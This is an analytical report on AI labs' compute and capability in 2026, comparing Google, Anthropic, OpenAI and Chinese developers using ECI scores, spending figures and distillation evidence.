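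The available reports suggest that Google was having trouble building a new model during the summer, not keeping a finished one secret out of caution. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, cites reports that Google scrapped and rebuilt part of Gemini 3.5 Pro after struggling to improve its coding and agentic skills. Google did not release Gemini 3.5 Pro before Gemini 4. FutureSearch also lists several prominent researchers who left Google, including Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, but it doesn't show how much their departures affected the models.

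There is better evidence that Google turned to coding agents late. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic on coding agents, and FutureSearch reports that Google's leaders admitted it. Coding and agents made up 58% of version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis's index, which may help explain why Google ranked seventh on that index in September but third among the five American labs on the ECI.

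Google then caught up quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) placed Carbon second on its coding-agent index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5, and noted that Google had "historically underperformed" there. Three weeks later, Neon scored 59 on the same index, one point above Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Neon cost $6.86 per task, less than half as much as Fable 5.2. A one-point lead means little, but Google no longer had a clear weakness in coding agents.

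It is hard to tell how much Google's focus on fast, cheap models was a choice and how much it came from trouble with larger ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash almost matched the ECI score of Gemini 3.1 Pro three months after the larger model came out. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also unusually fast. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured it at 1.6 minutes per task, compared with 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and 6.4 for Claude Opus 4.8. A company that wanted to serve huge numbers of people would have good reason to build such models. But in July, FutureSearch was still forecasting how well Gemini 3.5 Pro would score, so Google may not have planned to release only Flash models that summer.

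Google's newer models are not especially cheap. At standard prices, Carbon cost $7.76 per task, about a quarter more than GPT-6 Astra. Neon cost $6.44 and produced text almost twice as fast as Carbon. *'3x the speed and 60% of the cost'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app. So speed still seems to matter a great deal to Google, but the company has stopped relying on small models to compete.

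### Is Google underrated?

Some of Google's strengths have little effect on a general score. Carbon led four of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's index, including those of scientific work and factual knowledge. Its hallucination rate (how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one) was 11%, compared with 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. For someone who needs reliable facts, Carbon could be the better choice even though other models now have higher overall scores.

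Voters on the Arena leaderboard also like Gemini's answers. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings, shows Carbon, Argon and Neon in the top three places for text in the week to 22 November. Carbon had 1,527 points, slightly more than Claude Fable 5.2, which was seventh with 1,503. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months before Fable 5.2, also had 1,503 points, though the two are almost 20 points apart on the ECI. The votes are therefore good evidence that people like Gemini's style, but not that it is the most capable model.

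Google also works on much more than language models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page lists separate models for images, video, music, robotics and interactive worlds. Rankings of language models leave these out, although some of DeepMind's compute presumably goes into them. The page doesn't compare these models with rivals' models, so it doesn't show that Google leads in each area.

Google's finances are another reason to expect it to stay competitive. FutureSearch puts its capital spending at about $205 billion, and its advertising income makes it less dependent on investors than OpenAI or Anthropic. But Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that capital spending already consumed most of the leading hyperscalers' operating profits, while Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter. Google can afford to keep buying chips, but its rivals now have the revenue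 to rent many more than before, including some of Google's.

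## How did Anthropic reach the top with less compute than its rivals?

Anthropic took the ECI record in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, although it had entered the year with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute. The gap was modest, and differences in how the two companies used their chips could plausibly outweigh it. Anthropic's success at coding then brought in enough revenue to rent far more compute, so its next record, in November, is weaker evidence that a lab can lead with less compute than its rivals.

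### A gap of about a third

Anthropic probably ended 2025 with about 1.2 million H100 equivalents (1.4 gigawatts), compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million (1.9 gigawatts). Spending suggests a wider gap in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's cloud bill in 2024 was just over 40% of OpenAI's.

The two companies were closer in compute for research and training. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, which is about 60% of its cloud bill. If the same share of its compute went to research and training in December 2025, Anthropic had roughly 0.7 million H100e for that work, compared with OpenAI's 0.87 million.

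OpenAI's 46% lead in total compute shouldn't decide which lab has the better model. Even if OpenAI had turned that whole lead into extra training compute, the coefficient from the MIT study implies that a score of 80% would have risen only to about 82%. Anthropic's case is therefore much less surprising than that of DeepSeek, which had a small fraction of the leaders' compute.

### From Claude 3 to Claude Fable 5.2

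The table compares Anthropic's main releases with the best rival model at the time, using Epoch AI's data from September 2026.

| Anthropic's model | Release | Score | Best rival at the time | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 119.5 | GPT-4, 126.2 | −6.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | GPT-4, 126.2 | +0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | GPT-4o, 128.8 | +1.2 |
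| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | o1, 142.7 | −0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.0 | o3, 147.1 | −4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | −3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | −4.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | +0.8 |

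Anthropic had already led the index twice in 2024, for 40 days with Claude 3 Opus and 84 days with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it had only about 54% of OpenAI's compute at the end of that year. Its leads were too small to show that either model was the best, but Anthropic was clearly competitive. OpenAI's first reasoning models then took the lead, and Anthropic didn't regain it for 21 months.

Between March 2023 and 1 September 2026, Anthropic held the record for 208 days, or 16% of the time. That is five times as long as Google, which owned far more chips. OpenAI, probably the largest user of compute in December 2025, held it about 80% of the time.

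Claude Fable 5's lead in June was also partly due to timing. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro almost seven weeks earlier, and the frontier usually gains about 1.8 points in seven weeks. Fable 5 was only 0.8 points ahead, so its lead is better evidence that Anthropic had caught up than that it had pulled away.

OpenAI later regained the record with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic took it back in November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra soon scored about the same.

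Anthropic's advantage in coding has been steadier. Even while GPT-6 Astra had the higher general score, Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering.

### Why the smaller budget was enough

Anthropic's focus on business customers is the most popular explanation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited the company's lead largely to this focus. That is a journalist's opinion, but the focus is well documented. *Meet the father of Claude*, a profile by the investment firm InterCapital, reports that about 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, while OpenAI earns most of its revenue from consumers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that over 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and about 250 of them brought in more than $10 million each.

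Training data is a plausible link between who buys Claude and why it is good, which these numbers don't explain. Many businesses pay for coding, and SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic bought more coding tasks for reinforcement learning than any other lab. That would explain Claude's strength in software engineering, but less of Fable 5's lead on the ECI, which also tests mathematics and images.

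There is stronger evidence that Anthropic could put a larger share of its compute into research because it had fewer consumers to serve. OpenAI, with around a billion users, spent a larger share on inference. This narrows the gap in research compute but doesn't close it.

Anthropic may also get more work out of its chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that assigns each job to the most suitable of four kinds of chips, made by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic says the software lowers its costs, but the description, which comes from the company's IPO prospectus, doesn't include a measurement of the savings.

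There is little evidence on whether staffing helped Anthropic reach the top. Most of Meta's 2025 recruits came from OpenAI, so Anthropic probably lost fewer researchers to Meta than OpenAI did. But OpenAI then held the ECI record until June 2026, except for 23 days, so the departures did it no obvious harm.

Anthropic also uses Claude heavily in its own work. According to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, Claude produces more than 80% of the production code the company merges, and its engineers ship eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean better research, and OpenAI also uses its own models, so these figures don't show that Anthropic gained an advantage over OpenAI.

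Anthropic expects this effect to grow. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes using AI to improve AI as the company's core business plan. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. So by its own account, it had not reached that threshold when Fable 5 took the record five months earlier.

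### The cost of buying too little

Anthropic deliberately spent less than OpenAI. In December 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said some competitors were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). Some investors approved of Anthropic's restraint. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) linked OpenAI's heavy spending to weaker demand for its shares.

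Demand for Claude then grew much faster than Anthropic had expected. Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth in a year, but revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI told its investors Anthropic's caution now looked "less like discipline and more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive".

Customers noticed the shortage. Kim (2026), in *The great compute crunch*, describes heavy users of AI who reached their limits after a few prompts and planned their workdays around peak hours. Anthropic eased its own limits when it got more compute. In May, when it rented the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX, it doubled how much paying customers could use its coding tool, Claude Code, in a five-hour period. It also stopped lowering the limits at peak times for two of its subscription plans, according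 to *Anthropic’s growth is outrunning its compute*. The deal provided 300 megawatts within a month, roughly a fifth of Anthropic's estimated capacity at the end of 2025.

The compute shortage may also have led Anthropic to limit the release of its Claude Mythos model, which it initially offered only to a handful of partner companies. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, suggested this as a possible reason, and OpenAI repeated the suggestion to its investors. When reporters asked Anthropic about it, the company referred them to its finance chief's remarks about a new compute deal, which neither confirm nor rule out the suggestion. A company can also restrict a powerful model for safety reasons.

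Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half of all its spending on compute and infrastructure. The company states in its prospectus that this capacity costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. It blames the quarter's operating loss mainly on short-term compute and on $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's adjusted operating margin, which excludes those charges and stock-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%.

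Anthropic also depends on rivals for much of its compute, a risk it wouldn't face if it owned its data centres. Its prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own needs first. Its agreements with SpaceX, which owns xAI, could cost up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that SpaceX could give notice on the first agreement in January 2027 and withdraw its capacity by early April.

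### How better models paid for more compute

Claude's success at coding came before most of Anthropic's expansion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that coding agents reached a critical level of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was then about $9 billion. It more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion in August.

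When Opus 4.5 came out, it was three points below the ECI record and level with GPT-5, which was more than three months older. Customers were probably paying for its coding skill more than for its general capability. An ECI ranking from late 2025 would therefore have been a poor guide to which lab was about to earn the money for a large expansion.

According to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, its compute spending grew with its revenue. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

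| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute spending | Compute as a share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | 70% | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion. Compute spending tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, but compute itself probably grew less because much of the extra capacity was expensive.

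Anthropic's compute spending has grown just as steeply over the longer term. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts it at $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year, so Anthropic has been catching up. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would spend almost $40 billion in a year, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic may therefore still have had less compute than OpenAI when it released Fable 5.2, but the gap was probably smaller than in December 2025.

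Anthropic's plans also changed as demand grew. In December 2025, it told investors that it would spend $180 billion on rented servers by 2029. By September 2026, it had signed deals worth as much as $517 billion over roughly a decade, according to an analysis by The Information summarised in 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛*. The two totals cover different periods, so they aren't directly comparable. The deals cover at least 14.8 gigawatts, about ten times Anthropic's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. The article attributes the purchases to demand for Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work. In one of the largest deals, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion in April for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, as Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported.

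In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic put its total commitments at $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. October's lower total of $542 billion to $567 billion appears to leave out leases that hadn't yet begun. Global Data Center Hub valued those leases at about $321 billion at the end of June (*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). A filing on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due within a year of September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

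Most of this money would buy compute years from now, and some of the compute may never arrive. Cape Fear Advisors counts $213.8 billion of arrangements that either side could end or that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals. Anthropic's income is also less certain than its bills. Rubio-Licht (2026) notes in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use Claude, often without a long-term contract. If customers moved to a better model, Anthropic would lose income but still have to pay for much of its compute.

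### Borrowing against future revenue

Some of Anthropic's compute expansion began before its revenue surged. In November 2025, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, more than five times its annualised revenue at the time. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing these plans and finds that companies arranged much of it in early 2026, before the surge.

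Anthropic didn't have to borrow most of this money itself. In the largest arrangement, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, the company can sell the chips, and Broadcom, which helps make them, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the unprotected part. Other companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for Anthropic, with Google backing part of the rent.

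These lenders were betting on future sales of Claude, which shows that a lab with promising models can get compute before it has earned enough to pay for it. Support from Broadcom and Google, which both profit when Anthropic uses more TPUs, also mattered. A start-up with an equally good model but no such partners might have had to pay much more for compute or wait for it.

### Cause and effect in both directions

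In the "compute feedback loop" that You and Bye describe, better AI brings more revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute produces better AI. Anthropic's history in 2026 supports the first two steps well, but the last is harder to test. Anthropic's compute rose from 54% of OpenAI's at the end of 2024 to 68% a year later, and its models caught up during the following six months. The extra compute may have helped, but Anthropic was also changing its methods and training data.

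The link between model quality and revenue isn't perfect either. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to a period when Claude was less useful than its rivals in practice, but Fable 5 still held the ECI record at the start of September. He also mentions a possible seasonal dip in use and customers' concerns about how Fable stores their data. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million.

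The loop makes it harder to tell from a ranking at a single date how much compute contributes to a firm's position. If OpenAI and Anthropic have both the most compute and the best models at the end of 2026, that will be partly because their earlier models attracted the money for that compute. Comparing models with the compute their developers had a year earlier would reduce this problem but not remove it, because investors can pay for compute in anticipation of a good model. The problem is smaller for Google and Meta, whose advertising businesses can pay for chips whether or not their models succeed.

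## How close can developers with a tenth of the compute come?

In December 2026, IFP estimated that the top five American developers had about ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese developers. Chinese developers usually took four to ten months to match a leading American model that year. No Chinese model has held the ECI record, but in July 2026 one passed the best models from Google, Meta and xAI.

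### DeepSeek's small training runs

DeepSeek, which the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer set up, doesn't publish how many chips it has. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the two firms had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Perhaps 30,000 of them were H20s, which Nvidia weakened to about 15% of an H100's peak 8-bit speed to comply with American export rules. At that speed, the whole fleet would have equalled about 25,000 H100e, or 6% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2024.

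DeepSeek became famous for a much smaller number, the $5.6 million training cost given in its December 2024 technical report on V3. The figure is based on 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. It covers V3's final training run, including a short post-training stage. It leaves out staff, earlier research, all the experiments that led to the final design, and the later work that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1.

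The figure is credible for V3's final training run, which is all it covers. The usual approximation, applied only to V3's active parameters (those it uses for each token), gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the run. DeepSeek's chips could have done that in the stated time at a third of their peak 16-bit speed, which is a normal rate. But final runs took only 12% to 23% of R&D compute spending at the two Chinese developers that Denain and Wu studied. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the cost of V3's final run implies R&D compute spending of $25 million to $45 million.

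Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much, assuming that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and added little compute in post-training. R1 came out in January 2025, about a month after the full version of o1, and scored 139.7 on the ECI to o1's 142.7. Their 90% intervals narrowly miss overlapping, so o1 was probably better, but by no more than the frontier advances in two or three months.

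DeepSeek didn't stay that close. V4 Pro, released in April 2026, took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, more than twice as much as R1. It scored 149.2, while GPT-5.5 Pro had set a record of 161.7 the day before. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored higher than V4 Pro eight and a half months earlier. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, used its own measure and put V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier. V4 Pro was still the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

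An updated V4 Pro scored 155.2 in August, level with Meta's best model at the time. Meta's lab probably had about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025.

### Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max

Two other Chinese developers got closer than DeepSeek in the summer of 2026. Moonshot, a start-up, released Kimi K3 in July, and the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 Max in August. The table uses Epoch AI's data from September. The delay is the time since the first American model with a higher score came out.

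| Model | Release | Score | 90% interval | Points below the record | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | 147.5–151.2 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | 147.8 | 143.4–150.5 | 14.0 | 9.8 |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 | 10.5 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
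| Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2026 | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (updated) | August 2026 | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 | 7.3 | 6.2 |

When K3 came out, the best scores from Google, Meta and xAI were 154.6, 154.3 and 153.9. K3's interval overlaps with those of all three models. If the errors were normally distributed and independent, the chance that K3 was really better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro would be about nine in ten. Qwen 3.8 Max also beat all three American companies' best scores when it was released.

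Both leads were brief. By mid-August, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was practically level with K3 and slightly above Qwen, while xAI and Qwen were too close to rank. Gemini 4 Argon then scored about nine points higher than K3.

Moonshot claimed more for K3 than the ECI supports. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire says K3 is probably the best Chinese model and the best open-weight model, and that Moonshot compares it with Anthropic's Claude Fable. But Claude Fable 5 scored five points higher than K3 on the ECI, and the two models' intervals barely touch.

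Tests outside the usual public benchmarks also show a larger gap. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' AI testing centres, tested K3's ability to attack computer systems and placed it significantly below the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, requires a model to turn software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but couldn't manage the hardest levels. Attacking computer systems is a narrow skill, so these results can't show how good K3 is in general.

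Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, argues more broadly that open-weight models can look very strong but sometimes generalise less well than proprietary ones. Clark cites British government tests in which the gap between the two was smallest on narrow cyber tasks. Anthropic competes with the makers of open-weight models, but the evidence Clark cites comes from the government.

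Moonshot's next model gives better evidence of general ability, because most of the tests in Artificial Analysis's current index use private questions or answers that developers can't easily prepare for. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports a score of 46 to 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October. The standard version of Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44, so Moonshot's lead over part of Meta's range can't come only from tuning to public tests. The article puts K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, which was right in late October. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 65, which makes the gap 18 or 19 points.

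Averages over a longer period look slightly better for the Chinese developers. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. The two figures don't quite match, since the frontier usually takes almost seven months to gain 8 points.

### The same score with less training compute

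On several occasions, Chinese models have matched the ECI score of an earlier American model with a small fraction of its training compute. The table combines Epoch AI's compute estimates and ECI scores.

| Later model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Earlier model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Compute ratio | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.7 | o1 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 142.7 | 10 | 1.1 |
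| R1 (updated, May 2025) | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.0 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 141.8 | 8 | 3.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 146.9 | 86 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 149.2 | GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | 7 | 8.5 |

The updated R1 is the most impressive case because it matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months after its release with an eighth of the compute, and Epoch AI considers both compute estimates fairly reliable. The compute estimates for o1, Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

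The later models also benefited from months of progress that was open to everyone. V4 Pro needed a seventh of GPT-5's compute, but by April 2026 OpenAI could presumably also have matched GPT-5 with less compute than the original took. It had used the time to build GPT-5.5 Pro instead. The ratios therefore measure how much less compute it takes to reach a level that someone else has already reached, and they overstate any lasting advantage in efficiency.

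A similar problem affects a popular estimate of Chinese labs' efficiency. Azhar and Petrovic (2026), in *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本*, describe a week of visits by American AI professionals to 14 Chinese AI and robotics companies. They estimate that China has an eighth of America's usable AI compute and about as much training capacity as America had in mid-2023. Conventional scaling laws, which relate performance to compute, would then place Chinese models more than two years behind. They estimate the actual lag at six to eight months, and calculate that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much out of each unit of compute as the scaling laws predict.

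But a Chinese lab in 2026 uses newer training methods than labs did in 2023. GPT-4, the best model of mid-2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scores 126 on the ECI. V4 Pro took less than half as much compute and scores 23 points higher. Much of this gain comes from methods that American labs invented or also use, so only part of the four- to sevenfold factor can be an advantage over current American rivals.

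Comparing models from the same months would avoid this problem, but there are few good pairs. In July 2025, Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3 that took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Eleven days later, OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which took 4.9 × 10²⁴. Alibaba's model scored four points higher, though the intervals overlap slightly, and gpt-oss-120b wasn't OpenAI's best model, since GPT-5 came out the same week. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that Alibaba's methods were worse.

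Moonshot's rise in 2026 also required larger models, so a developer can be efficient by American standards and still need more compute to improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion parameters for each token, almost three times as many as DeepSeek's V3. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens (an illustrative figure), the run would have taken about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or twice V4 Pro's total.

### Inventing better methods

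Epoch AI considers three ways for a lab to make up for having a tenth of its rivals' compute. It can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of their models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps that lab more than its rivals, because a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

Chinese labs have invented useful methods. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the record of earlier text that a model keeps in memory while it writes. Azhar and Petrovic report that MLA shrinks this record by 93% and spread through the Chinese industry within a year. DeepSeek also invented GRPO, which reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning by comparing several answers to the same question, so the lab doesn't have to train a second model to evaluate them.

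A shortage of compute may encourage this kind of work. A lab short of compute has more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while a lab planning an enormous training run has more to lose if an untested idea fails. Several of the labs the American visitors saw would adopt only changes that raised efficiency by at least 20%.

But testing ideas takes compute. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of it, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Some inventions also save more compute at larger scale, which favours richer labs. Those labs can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI therefore expects that if either group finds better methods faster, it will be the labs with more compute.

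DeepSeek also gives up much of the advantage it gains from new methods by publishing them. American labs can read about MLA and GRPO but keep many of their own methods secret.

### Copying the leaders' methods

Secrecy only delays copying. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and knowing that something is possible gives them a strong reason to attempt it. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, it gave only a rough outline of the design. Within seven months, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the training compute.

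Reasoning models spread even faster, and R1 is the best-known example. But rich labs can copy methods just as quickly. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method behind o1 within about two weeks of its announcement.

If a lab learned exactly how a new model worked on the day of its release, it would still have to train its own, which might take three months. In practice, it also has to run experiments to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, and they wouldn't need to run so many experiments if they could simply copy the results. Epoch AI doubts that copying favours poorer labs by anything like a factor of ten.

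### Distillation

Epoch AI finds distillation the most convincing of the three. Strictly, the term means training a smaller model on the probabilities a larger one assigns to possible next words. People now also use it for training on a stronger model's answers, which any paying customer can collect.

It doesn't take much data. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's answers with about 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what it used to train V3. The results show both the power of the method and its limits:

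| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

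A distilled model with a fifth of R1's active parameters scored less than five points below R1 on MATH but 22 points below it on GPQA. Judging distillation by MATH alone would therefore overstate how much of the gap it closes.

The evidence on broader ability is weaker. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on the reduction due to distillation. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than their full-size counterparts, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. But the mini models are often much worse at tasks that depend on knowing many facts. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence that distillation reduces compute severalfold, but less than tenfold.

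Distillation also can't replace all of a lab's own training. Skill at long tasks usually comes from large-scale reinforcement learning, for which the lab has to build the tasks and pay for the compute. The leaders can also restrict access to their best models.

The coefficient from the MIT study can be used to estimate roughly how much such savings help. If a leading lab scored 80% on a test, a lab with a tenth of its training compute and equally good methods would score about 65%. A threefold saving from distillation would raise that to 73%, and a fivefold saving to 76%. This fits Epoch AI's conclusion in April 2026 that the three methods together probably narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. K3, released three months later, came closer to the record than any other Chinese model in the table since R1 but didn't reach it.

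### Accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with it. Epoch AI calculates that at 10,000 tokens each, a length suggested by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, these exchanges would total 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into Qwen. Lambert thinks this much data could noticeably improve a model's post-training.

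Even if the accusation is true, it doesn't explain the ranking of the Chinese developers. Of the three, Epoch AI gives an amount of data only for MiniMax, whose best model in September was almost ten points below Moonshot's. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter. It competes with all three companies, and its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* urges democracies not to make it easier for China's Communist Party to catch up.

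Some independent evidence comes from comparing the words that different models overuse. This comparison suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and mentions suggestions that Anthropic's models may have learned from DeepSeek's.

K3's release in July made distillation a political issue. The title of Fedasiuk's (2026) essay, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, sums up one side of the debate. By September, US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Analysts told Osmonbekov that the companies' efficiency also helped explain their progress.

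The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did badly at hacking. That is plausible, because a model trained on another model's answers learns mainly the kinds of tasks those answers cover, and American developers try to stop their models from helping with attacks. But a smaller training run or a lack of suitable tasks for reinforcement learning could also explain it.

### The gap between the two countries

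Estimates of the national compute gap are close to IFP's 10 to 1 for developers. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts America's advantage at about 9 to 1. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly 7 to 1 and estimates that American labs lead by six to nine months. These estimates and Azhar and Petrovic's 8 to 1 look consistent, though they may rely on some of the same data.

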